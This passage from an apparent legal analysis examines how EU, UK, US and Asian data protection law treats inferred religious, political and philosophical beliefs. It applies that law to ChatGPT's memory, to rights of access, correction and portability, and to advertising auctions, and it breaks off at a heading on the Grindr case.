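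The UK kept the wording of Article 9 after leaving the EU, but the EU court's judgments after 2020 do not bind British courts, including all the ones that established how broadly the article now applies in the EU. The British regulator, the ICO, applies the article more narrowly to raw data, considering how certain an inference is and whether an organisation is drawing it deliberately. For example, many surnames suggest a religion or an ethnic origin, but the ICO does not expect a company to satisfy Article 9 just to keep its customers' names. Article 9 does apply if the company picks out certain surnames to advertise to people of one religion.

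British and EU law treat a deliberately inferred belief similarly. Both differ from the American laws mainly in that they cover political beliefs and require a special justification in advance. The table compares how the regimes outside the EU treat an inferred label.

| Regime | Is the inference covered? | Which beliefs? | What duty follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if a business uses it to profile someone | Any belief or attitude, with extra rights for religious or philosophical beliefs and union membership | Disclose it and stop selling it on request; limit the use of sensitive information on request |
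| Colorado | Yes, if a controller uses it to indicate a listed trait | Religious beliefs | Obtain consent, unless the exception for quick deletion applies |
| US FTC Act | The FTC treated its sale as unfair in the Gravy case, but no court has ruled on this | Religious beliefs and political leanings in that case | Avoid unfair practices; Gravy and Venntel must also follow their order |
| South Korea | Yes, according to the regulator's decision on Meta | Thoughts, beliefs and political views | Obtain separate consent, with few exceptions |
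| Japan | Not if it is a mere clue; unclear for a recorded label | Creed, including thought and faith | Obtain consent before acquiring the information |
| UK | Yes, if deliberate; otherwise it depends partly on how certain the inference is | Political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and union membership | Obtain explicit consent or meet another Article 9 exception |

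## ChatGPT's memory and the line between beliefs and values

Labels such as "likely Republican" and "probably Muslim" are easy to classify in one respect, because each names a party or a religion. The notes that a chatbot keeps about its user are often vaguer. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a memory, which is a set of notes that it uses in later conversations. Many of these notes record what a person wants or cares about without mentioning a creed. Article 9 of the GDPR lists philosophical beliefs but not values, so whether it covers these notes depends on when a value counts as a philosophical belief.

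### How ChatGPT writes and uses its notes

When OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024, it was a list of "saved memories". While answering a message, the model could send a plain-text sentence to a separate tool, which stored it. In later conversations, the software added the stored sentences to the text the model read before answering. The model did not change, and it read a stored sentence such as "User is learning Python" much as it would read a message from the user.

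Users could ask ChatGPT to save a note, but it also saved notes without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a screenshot in which someone types "I prefer work life balance" and the app saves "User prefers work-life balance".

In April 2025 ChatGPT's memory began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads many chats and writes up what seems useful, without waiting for a cue such as "remember". A stronger version became the default in June 2026, first for paying users in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to free users and other countries within weeks. The new version also revises notes over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can return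 to the old list, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

By October 2026 the memory could also use uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users of the new version see a summary instead of a list, and the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". A user who finds nothing about religion in the summary therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has stored nothing on the subject.

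The redesign matters legally because a summary compiled from hundreds of conversations, and perhaps from emails other people wrote, is closer to an inferred profile than a saved sentence was, which usually repeated something the user had said.

### OpenAI's policy on sensitive facts

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, it said it had steered ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user asks for it, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). This promise was still on OpenAI's help page on memory in January 2026. By October OpenAI had removed it from that page, where it now tells users that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it". The old promise remains on another OpenAI help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*. The new wording gives users less to hold OpenAI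 to, though it does not prove that ChatGPT stores more than before.

A more detailed policy appears in Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of the hidden instructions ChatGPT supposedly received in August 2025. OpenAI has not confirmed the text. The instructions prohibit storing information that "directly" asserts a user's religion, union membership, political affiliation or health, unless the user clearly requests it. The list resembles the one in Article 9 but omits philosophical beliefs.

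The same instructions allow notes that only suggest such a trait, for example "User frequently engages with LGBTQ+ advocacy content". They would presumably also allow a note that someone needs Sunday mornings free for church choir. The EU Court of Justice rejected this distinction between direct and indirect disclosure in the case about Lithuanian officials' partners. If the copy is genuine, OpenAI told its model to avoid the most obvious special category data but allowed notes that Article 9 probably also covers.

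The exception for requests is easier to defend because a user who types "remember that I'm a Quaker" comes close to giving explicit consent, at least to using that fact to improve answers in later chats. When ChatGPT saves the same note without being asked, OpenAI needs to have obtained consent in some other way.

### What 2,050 memory entries contained

Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research. Each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days, and nearly all lived in the United States, Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The participants used their right of access to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. The researchers searched the histories for the messages ChatGPT uses to store notes and found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

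The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory" to find out who had initiated the entry. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained one. They therefore attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT, although OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked" it to remember. The search may have missed some requests, since the phrases listed in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

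A larger sample supports this. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analysed 12,112 memory entries from 766 users and found signs that the user had asked for the entry in only 0.6% of them. The figure is rough, because a language model did the labelling and the whole analysis took a few hours, but users evidently seldom ask ChatGPT to save these entries.

Most entries nevertheless restate what the user said. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each entry with everything the user had written. It classified 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and the remaining 9% as having weak or no support. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana", which is likely but not certain. Some entries without support may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given.

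On these ratings, roughly three-quarters of the entries are provided data in new words, and up to a quarter are inferred. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of entries are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, is less informative because it is based on the share of an entry's words that appear anywhere in the user's history. Many ordinary words will appear in a long history whether or not the entry is accurate.

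GPT-4o also labelled the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It found special category data in 7% of them, or about 143 entries, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. The paper does not say which participants this percentage covers, but it must be the 65 with entries, so about 35 people were affected. Even if all 84 entries that users requested were sensitive, which is unlikely, ChatGPT would have stored about 60 sensitive entries without a request, contrary to OpenAI's policy at the time.

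Health information appeared in 61% of the 143 entries. The remaining 56 or so contained only other kinds of special category data, such as ethnicity, religion or politics, so the study is much stronger evidence about health than about beliefs.

The labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers labeled 100 English entries by hand, and their labels matched each other's 88% of the time and GPT-4o's 74% of the time on average. The 74% covers both legal labels, so agreement on special category data alone could be higher or lower. Errors matter more when a category is rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 3% of the entries without special category data, those errors would make up nearly 60 of the 143 it flagged.

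The sample is small and includes 58 men. All participants were willing to hand over their chat histories, and people with the most sensitive conversations were probably less willing to do so, which would make the results too low. The study also predates the June 2026 version of memory, so it doesn't measure how much a continually updated summary contains.

### Psychological notes and notes about other people

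Of the entries, 52% described the user's state of mind. The researchers sorted these into categories from psychology, such as desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs. GPT-4o agreed with the human readers on the categories 93% of the time. Desires, which include preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Beliefs appeared in 11% of them, or about 6% of all entries.

"Belief" is much broader in this scheme than in Article 9. It includes a person's values and self-image, and the paper's example is a user who relies on ChatGPT because doctors are hard to reach. A note on someone's deepest goals may instead be classed under "desires". We therefore can't tell from the figures how many entries contain philosophical beliefs in the legal sense, but they show that ChatGPT often records what people want from life.

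Dash and colleagues also trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and to suggest less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test with 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewordings as more private. Rewording may help a careful user, but it makes people disguise their questions to avoid notes they never requested. It also works badly for values, because someone who wants advice that fits her convictions has to mention them.

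Some notes concern people who may never have used ChatGPT. Garimella found identifying information about others in 703 entries, which came from more than a quarter of the users. An entry such as "User argues with her brother Tom about his support for a far-right party" records the brother's political opinion. The EU Court of Justice held in the Facebook case that Article 9 applies whether the information is about the user or someone else. Even if the user agreed to the memory feature, she can't consent on Tom's behalf to the processing of his political opinion.

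### Why far more than 28% of the entries are personal data

According to the study, only 28% of the entries contain personal data. Under the GDPR, the share must be close to 100%, because the regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person and ChatGPT stores each entry in one user's account to use in conversations with that user. "User prefers concise answers" contains no name, but OpenAI can connect it to the account holder. The Austrian courts applied the same reasoning to Austrian Post's party ratings, which were personal data because the company had attached them to named customers.

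The 28% figure is low because of the instructions given to GPT-4o. They listed types of personal data, such as name, address and economic identity, and allowed the model to mark anything else as "non-personal", with "language preference" as an example. The figure therefore measures the share of entries that contain recognisable personal details. It is useful for judging what a thief could learn from a stolen list without the account names, but not for deciding whether the GDPR applies.

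The 7% may be too low for a similar reason. GPT-4o received examples of special category data but not the Court's judgments on indirect disclosure, so it could easily have missed a note about church choir practice.

Even if Article 9 does not apply to a note about values, the GDPR's ordinary rules still give it some protection, including users' rights to access and correct it.

### When a value becomes a philosophical belief

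The GDPR does not define philosophical beliefs, but the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, set a standard in 1982 in *Campbell and Cosans v. the United Kingdom*. Two mothers in Scotland objected to corporal punishment at their sons' schools. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" in education, so the court had to decide whether the mothers had such a conviction or only an opinion.

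The court held that a conviction must reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. Roughly, the view must make sense, be sincerely held, fit together, and concern something that matters. It must also be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity. The mothers' view met the standard because it concerned a person's physical integrity, a weighty part of human life.

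British employment law turned this standard into a checklist. Tim Nicholson, the head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, lost his job and argued that the reason was his belief in man-made climate change and the moral duties that follow from it. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could be protected, and listed five criteria:

- The person genuinely holds the belief.
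- It is a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It reaches a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

In 2019, an employment tribunal rejected vegetarianism as a philosophical belief, partly because people avoid meat for many different reasons. Another accepted ethical veganism in 2020, after hearing how the claimant's view of animals governed his food, clothes and travel. A third decided in 2022 that supporting Rangers, a Glasgow football club, was not a philosophical belief, however devoted the fan. These rulings do not bind other tribunals, but they show that a strong attachment does not meet the criteria without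 a set of ideas about how people should live.

Two of the criteria fit inferred profiles badly. The requirement that someone genuinely hold the belief can't apply to a note that may be wrong, since the EU Court of Justice protects incorrect information too. The test should be whether the belief named in the note would qualify if someone held it. The requirement that a belief deserve respect makes sense when an employee wants an employer to tolerate his views, but a person whom a database wrongly describes as a fascist needs protection at least as much as one it describes as a pacifist. In practice, a label like "fascist" would usually count as a political opinion anyway.

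Data protection law in general should arguably also set a lower threshold for beliefs than employment law does. Employment law requires employers to tolerate a belief and sometimes adapt to it, so tribunals have reason to be selective. Someone who invokes Article 9 asks only that others handle a record about her with care. However, the German text of the article refers to *weltanschauliche Überzeugungen*, convictions that belong to a world view, which suggests something more comprehensive than a single preference.

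The Strasbourg standard is probably the better guide in the EU, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives freedom of thought the same meaning as the Convention does. The *Grainger* criteria are authoritative only in Britain, and the tribunal developed them for discrimination claims rather than databases.

### Six memory entries

The table applies these standards, together with the EU court's rule on indirect disclosure, to six invented entries.

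| Entry | Does Article 9 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Prefers the Green Party" | Covered | It names a political opinion, and it makes no difference whether the user said so or ChatGPT guessed it |
| "Is vegan because she thinks killing animals is wrong" | Covered | It states a moral conviction about a weighty matter that shapes how she lives |
| "Avoids pork and alcohol" | Arguable | It mentions no belief, but many readers would infer that the user is Muslim |
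| "Thinks people should rely on themselves, not on the state" | Arguable | It is probably a political opinion, though it could be a remark about her own family |
| "Wants a job that leaves time for her children" | Not covered | It is a preference about her own life |
| "Puts loyalty before fairness" | Not covered | It ranks two values but contains no coherent view of how people should live |

The diet entries show that one added detail can turn a note about habits into a note about beliefs. OpenAI's help page once used "Remember that I am vegetarian" as an example of a harmless request. On the British tribunal's reasoning, vegetarianism alone is not a philosophical belief. If ChatGPT adds the user's reason, the note may describe one, and if it adds that she fasts on certain days, the note may indicate her religion. A system that continually merges details into a richer summary will produce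 notes about beliefs more often than one that stores each detail separately.

The entry on loyalty is the hardest to exclude from protection. Loyalty and fairness are weighty matters, so the entry passes that part of the test, but it fails on cogency and cohesion because it does not specify whom she is loyal to or what she would do for them. One could also argue that it indirectly discloses her politics, since Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) found that American conservatives gave more moral weight to loyalty to one's group than liberals did. But the link holds only on average, and a reader could infer very little about one person's vote from a single entry. If a company combined it with 20 similar scores and recorded "probably conservative", the law would protect that label.

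The line between beliefs and values gives companies a reason to store values instead of beliefs. A campaign might find "puts loyalty before fairness" more useful than a party label for wording a message, and the entry is easier to keep without consent. Cambridge Analytica's personality scores raised the same problem. Treating all values as philosophical beliefs would be too broad a remedy, because almost every preference expresses some value. An assistant would need explicit consent to remember that its user likes work-life balance.

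It is better to assess the profile as a whole. A single value score can stay outside Article 9, but a detailed value profile should fall within it if a reader could work out the person's religion or politics fairly confidently, even if no entry names either. This follows from the Court's reasoning on indirect disclosure, though it leaves open how confident the reader has to be.

### The AI Act's ban and why it does not reach text

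The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR for one kind of inference. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies even if the person consents. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some categorisation by law enforcement.

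The act defines biometric data as data obtained through technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as faces and fingerprints. The meaning of what someone types is not such a characteristic. The ban therefore stops a company from selling a system that guesses people's politics from their photographs, but not from making the same guess from two years of chats.

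A chatbot that inferred a user's religion from the sound of her voice would fall under the ban, but one that inferred it from a transcript of the same conversation would not. The European Commission drew a similar distinction in its 2025 guidelines on the act's separate ban on recognising emotions at work and in schools. It considers emotion inference to be based on biometric data when it relies on how a person types, but not when it relies on the content of the text.

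The fact that people choose their words but can't avoid showing their faces only partly justifies the distinction, because they don't choose what a model infers from their words. Someone who chats about Taylor Swift and Tesla has no reason to think she is discussing her political party. Article 9 of the GDPR remains the main protection against inferences from text, and a company can still satisfy it by obtaining the user's explicit consent.

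## Access, correction and transfer: moving memories between chatbots

A user who has agreed to a chatbot's memory may want to see her profile, correct it and take it to a rival service. Her GDPR rights to access, correct and erase data (Articles 15, 16 and 17) apply to inferences as well as to her own statements. Her right to data portability (Article 20) probably does not cover inferences, although chatbot companies now offer tools that move some of them.

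### How the export and import tools work

Users usually move memories between chatbots by asking the old one to write out the information it has about them, then pasting the answer into the new one. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that requests every stored memory and any other information about the user from past conversations, in the user's own words where possible. Claude extracts the key information from the pasted text and stores it as separate entries. Users leaving Claude can copy its memory from the settings or ask Claude to write it out verbatim.

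The prompt lists instructions, personal details, projects, goals, tools and preferences, followed by "any other stored context". Most beliefs would fit only in that last category. Claude would not keep many of them anyway, because Anthropic designed its memory to focus on work and warns that it may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Users can add these details by hand.

Sanglaji announced a similar tool for Google's chatbot, Gemini, in *Make the switch* (2026). According to 9to5Google, the tool uses a prompt to get the old chatbot to "sum up what you know about me". This newly written summary can contain inferences that the old service had never stored, so a transfer can create a value profile where none existed.

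Gemini also accepts entire chat histories, in ZIP files of up to 5 GB. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains that Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including to train AI models. Google at first did not offer imports in the European Economic Area and the UK, where people have a legal right to portability. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* dates the British announcement to 29 April 2026, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports a wider European rollout.

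ChatGPT users can download a ZIP file with their chat history and "other relevant account data", according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The file can take seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. OpenAI's instructions do not mention memory, but Garimella extracted memory entries from the exports of more than 1,200 people, so exports do include the older saved notes. They may not include the summary that ChatGPT compiles in the background, which the user may have to copy separately.

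She also can't be sure that a copied answer is complete. Anthropic's prompt ends with a request for the old chatbot to confirm that it has listed everything, but if it missed an entry, it may wrongly do so.

### Access to inferred data

The right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data a company has stored about them. It covers all personal data "concerning" the person, whoever produced the data. The European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines on access therefore include inferred data, such as a credit score. The company normally has one month to reply.

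In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the EU Court of Justice held that a "copy" of personal data means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. ChatGPT's memory summary would not meet this standard, because it may omit details. In a case against Austrian Post the same year, the Court held that a person can ask who has actually received her data, so a general answer such as "advertisers" is normally not enough.

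The right of access covers only the data a company holds. If a chatbot infers from a question about fasting that a user is Muslim, adjusts its answer and stores nothing, there may be no record of the inference for her to see. A company whose chatbot makes new inferences in every conversation could therefore know a great deal about its users but have few inferences to disclose.

### When a company may refuse a request

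The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) concerned a man in Austria who subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for his data 13 days later. The company refused, citing reports that he systematically signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

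The Court held in March 2026 that a company may refuse even a person's first request if it proves that the person made it to create an artificial claim for compensation, rather than to learn about the processing or check that it was lawful. A history of many requests followed by compensation claims can serve as evidence. A court should also consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, and how soon afterward they made the request.

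The Court of Justice of the European Union made clear in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) that this exception is narrow. Under the same judgment, people whose requests a company wrongly refuses can claim compensation for the refusal itself, including for their uncertainty about whether the company is processing their data. They must prove that they suffered harm and did not mainly cause it themselves.

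Someone who has used a chatbot for two years has an obvious reason to ask about her profile. A journalist who opens an account, hints at her religion and asks for the resulting notes should also be safe from refusal, because she wants to learn how the company processes data.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make it easier for companies to refuse access requests. Under the November 2025 text, they could reject a request as abusive if the person made it for purposes other than protecting her data. They would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. This would narrow a 2023 judgment in which the Court let a patient obtain his dental records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them to prepare a claim against his dentist.

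People often request their data for more than one purpose. Someone who suspects that a company rejected her because of a religion it inferred wants both to check the data and to gather evidence for a lawsuit. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) describes how Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and cites a prediction in a European Trade Union Institute study that the proposal will weaken employees' data rights. The Court's test addresses manufactured claims without putting these other uses at risk, so the case for a broader exception is weak.

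### What a company must explain about a profile

A label such as "probably religious" is hard to dispute without knowing where it came from. The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert appointed by a Viennese court wanted the firm to disclose much more, including its mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor.

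The Court of Justice of the European Union set a more practical standard in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-203/22* (2025). Under that standard, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

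The Court also limited companies' ability to refuse access by citing trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled out such a blanket exception.

Language models make this duty both easier and harder to meet. The company can ask the model why it wrote a note, but the answer may be plausible and have little to do with how the model produced the note. A better method would be to remove the remark about the prayer group, run the model again several times, and check whether its notes still describe the user as religious. ChatGPT already shows some of the chats, files and emails behind a personalised answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may omit some factors.

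The right's main weakness is that it clearly applies only to the significant, fully automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. A chatbot that uses a value profile to choose a friendlier tone makes no such decision. The Court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit agency, widened this category. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into or end a contract. If a landlord relied on a chatbot company's "trustworthiness" score in this way, the company would have to explain the score.

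### Correcting an opinion about someone

Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data, but an inference is more like an opinion than a fact. In *Nowak*, the 2017 case that the Austrian courts cited against Austrian Post, the Court considered how to correct an opinion. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data.

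This did not allow Nowak to correct his wrong answers. The Court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day of the exam, so a wrong answer accurately records a gap in his knowledge. He could have demanded a correction if someone had mixed up two scripts or lost some pages, or if the comments did not accurately record the examiner's assessment. Data protection law did not let him replace the examiner's judgement with his own.

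A user can therefore correct a profile if it contains another person's data, such as remarks her brother typed on her account. She can also object if the software turned "may be religious" into "is religious" when it merged two notes. It is less clear whether she can correct a guess that is reasonable given the evidence but wrong. The company could compare itself to the examiner and argue that the note accurately records its model's output.

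That comparison is unconvincing because a memory has a different purpose from an exam script. The company keeps the memory to adapt future answers to the user, and it can't do this well if the memory is wrong about her. This view finds some support in *Deldits* (2025), where the Court held that Hungary had to correct the gender recorded for a transgender refugee. The register was meant to identify him, so the relevant information was his lived identity. For religion or values, the person's own account is usually the best evidence.

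Probabilities are harder to correct, because an estimate such as "60% likely to be religious" may be sound for people who write as she does, even if she is an atheist. Article 16 also lets her add her own statement to complete a record, and Article 18 lets her have the company restrict its use of disputed data while it checks their accuracy. Once she tells the company she is an atheist, it has little reason to keep using the estimate.

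ChatGPT users can type a correction into the memory summary without invoking any of these rights. But a correction in one service does not change a copy the user has pasted into another. The GDPR requires a controller to notify recipients of corrections to data it disclosed to them, but here the user shared the data herself.

Erasing a memory can also take several steps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT does not delete the source. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved memory fully to delete the note, the chat it came from, and any mention in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. If a user switches memory off but keeps her chats, ChatGPT can create new notes from them when she switches it back on. For a similar reason, the Austrian courts kept their ban on Austrian Post's ratings even after the ratings had been deleted.

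Under Article 17, a user can demand erasure if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent she has withdrawn. The article covers inferences because it is not limited to data she provided.

### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

*Nowak* leaves the examiner's judgement alone, and companies could claim the same freedom for their software. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two Oxford academics, objected to this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that data protection law concentrates on what goes into a system and gives people too little control over the conclusions that come out. Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing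 one, a company would have to show:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the company's purpose;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. For example, a company might label a user "probably religious" because she never opens its writing assistant on Sunday mornings. The company would have to justify treating this as evidence of religion, explain why a writing assistant needs to know her religion, and report how often such labels are right. Many people sleep late on Sundays, so the label would probably fail the accuracy requirement even if it met the other two.

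Later judgments partly provide this right. Schrems's case against Meta limited how companies can combine data for advertising, which partly addresses the first requirement. The Court's broad reading of Article 9 usually means a company needs explicit consent to infer someone's religion or politics, although consent does not make a guess reasonable. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* helps people challenge a result, but it only requires the company to explain the result, not justify it. A company could truthfully explain that it relies on data from Sunday mornings, even if that is a poor basis for the inference.

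The largest gap is that these judgments do not require a company to publish error rates or test a value profile's reliability before using it. The GDPR does have a general principle of accuracy, and its preamble calls for appropriate statistical procedures in profiling. People have the least protection when a profile contains values that fall outside Article 9 and affects them through many small adjustments rather than one important decision.

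The strongest objection to the proposal is the burden of justifying inferences. A chatbot has to draw countless inferences to be useful, and nobody wants it to justify a guess that someone asking about nappies has a baby. Limiting the right to high-risk inferences reduces this burden but, like Solove's risk-based test, usually leaves the company to classify the risk. The requirement of statistical reliability seems the most workable because outsiders can test it by counting how many labels are wrong, even though people may never agree on whether an inference is "acceptable".

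### Why portability stops at inferences

Article 20 covers data that a person "has provided to" a controller, if the controller processes them automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. The person can receive these data in a structured, machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have the controller send them directly to another service.

In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include observed data, such as search histories and fitness tracker readings, because people supply these by using a service. They excluded data that a company infers or derives from what people provide, such as a credit score. Under this reading, the user can transfer her chats but not the company's conclusion that she is probably religious.

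The reasoning fits the text, since it would be odd to say that she provided a note she has never seen. It also protects the company's investment, because a competitor could otherwise get the results of its analysis for free. But the policy argument for portability is that people should be able to change services without starting again, and a personalised assistant's inferences are much of what they would lose. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works with technology companies, takes this view. One principle in its *AI & Data Portability* is that portability should include personal data used to customise an AI service, but not the model or its training data.

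The distinction is also hard to apply to chatbot memories, because they mix users' own statements with inferences. A company that followed the guidelines exactly would have to sort each note into one group or the other, which would be harder than handing over the whole memory.

The exclusion of inferences from Article 20 matters less for chatbots than for most other services. A user can obtain the inferences through her right of access and paste them into a rival chatbot, which can read them in almost any format. She can also transfer her chats so that the new model can generate its own inferences. But she has no right to have the old company send its inferences directly to the new one. Even for the data that Article 20 clearly covers, DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes direct transfer as typically still a work in progress.

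### The Digital Markets Act and chatbots

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes stricter duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. Article 6(9) requires them to give users free, continuous and real-time access to the data that users provide or generate through their activity. This clearly includes observed data. The article does not expressly mention inferences, though one could argue that a memory also results from the user's activity.

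The duty applies only to the services named in a designation, so Google's status as a gatekeeper for its search engine does not automatically cover Gemini. The services that can be designated under the act include virtual assistants, defined as software that handles requests by providing access to other services or controlling connected devices. A chatbot that only answers questions may not fit this definition, but one that reads a user's email and books train tickets arguably does. DTI reported in March 2026 that the Open Markets Institute and others had called on the Commission to designate virtual assistants and chatbots.

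The companies' own commitments do not fill the gap. In *Interoperable Context* (2026), OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion promise to support common formats for documents, instructions and other material that AI agents use. But they exempt conversation histories and memories, which they say users and platforms "may reasonably expect" to stay private within one service. Users have good reason to want their memories kept from strangers, but that does not justify making it hard for them to move those memories to another service. Doing so also makes it harder for customers to leave.

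### A profile that is easier to demand or steal

Easier transfers carry a privacy risk. Anthropic advertises in *Switch to Claude without starting over* that an import takes less than a minute. A jealous partner who picks up an unlocked phone could use the transfer prompt to get a summary of the owner's beliefs, worries and plans just as quickly. Reading two years of chats would take days, although someone who steals the full history can now have a language model summarise it.

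The right of access can also be misused. James Pavur, then a doctoral student at Oxford, showed this in 2019 by sending access requests to more than 150 organisations in his fiancée's name, with her permission. About a quarter of those that held data about her sent it without properly checking who was asking. OpenAI requires people who export their data from ChatGPT's settings to download the file while signed in to the same account. This guards against that kind of impersonation, but not against someone who has the user's phone.

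A more difficult problem is that someone with power over the user, such as a landlord, could pressure her to export her profile and hand it over "voluntarily". In the EU, consent is valid only if freely given, but an applicant who needs a flat may not dare to refuse or complain. British law makes it a crime in some situations to force people to obtain certain records about themselves, mainly health and criminal records. A chatbot's memory is not one of these records, although it may contain information about a person's health and criminal history.

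DTI is also concerned about the services that receive the data. It calls people's use of OpenClaw, an AI agent that many users give access to all their files and passwords, "wildly insecure". DTI runs a registry that vets companies before they receive direct transfers. Vetting helps against careless or dishonest recipients, but not when users copy and paste the text themselves.

The risks of exporting a profile justify safeguards more than they justify refusing exports. Companies could ask for a password again before an export, notify the account holder, and let her leave out entries about religion, politics or other people. Anthropic already suggests editing its prompt to exclude sensitive information. Refusing exports would protect her from some thieves, but the company would still have the profile, and she would have more trouble finding out what it contained.

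## Advertising: the fine over Grindr data and advertisements in chatbots

On 2 October 2026 Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined the advertising company Xandr 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million), its largest fine ever. Xandr, now owned by Microsoft, had shared data about Norwegian users of the dating app Grindr with potentially thousands of companies, according to Digi.no's *Datatilsynet gir Microsoft-selskap rekordbot* (2026). Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. The case concerned sexual orientation, but an advertising exchange handles data from a prayer app or a political party's app in the same way. Chatbots bring advertising closer to value profiles, because the company that sells the advertising space also keeps the user's conversations.

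### How an advertising auction passes data on

Many free apps sell their advertising space in an automatic auction each time a screen loads:

1. Software inside the app collects data about the phone and its user.
2. A supply-side platform, which sells space on behalf of apps, puts the data into a "bid request".
3. Demand-side platforms, which buy space on behalf of advertisers, receive the request, look for the user in their own records and decide how much to bid.
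4. The winner's advertisement appears, usually within a fraction of a second.

The losing bidders receive the data too, since they need it to decide on a bid. A user who sees one advertisement for running shoes may therefore have had their data sent to hundreds of companies.

The Norwegian Consumer Council, which is publicly funded, commissioned technical tests of Grindr in 2019. According to Datatilsynet's *Décision n° 20/02136-18* (2021), the Council found that the app shared users' GPS location, age, gender, IP address and advertising ID with advertising companies, along with the app's name. An advertising ID is a number that identifies a phone to advertisers across different apps. A company that receives the same number from a news app, a shop and Grindr can combine the data from all three. In *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint* (Kaldestad, 2026), the Council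 describes how companies combine such data into profiles that include people's health, sexual orientation and political views.

Datatilsynet's finding against Xandr is narrower. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the authority considered it proven that Xandr had processed at least people's advertising IDs, their IP addresses and the fact that they were using Grindr. Xandr had acted as both a supply-side and a demand-side platform in the auction.

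### Why using Grindr counts as data about sexual orientation

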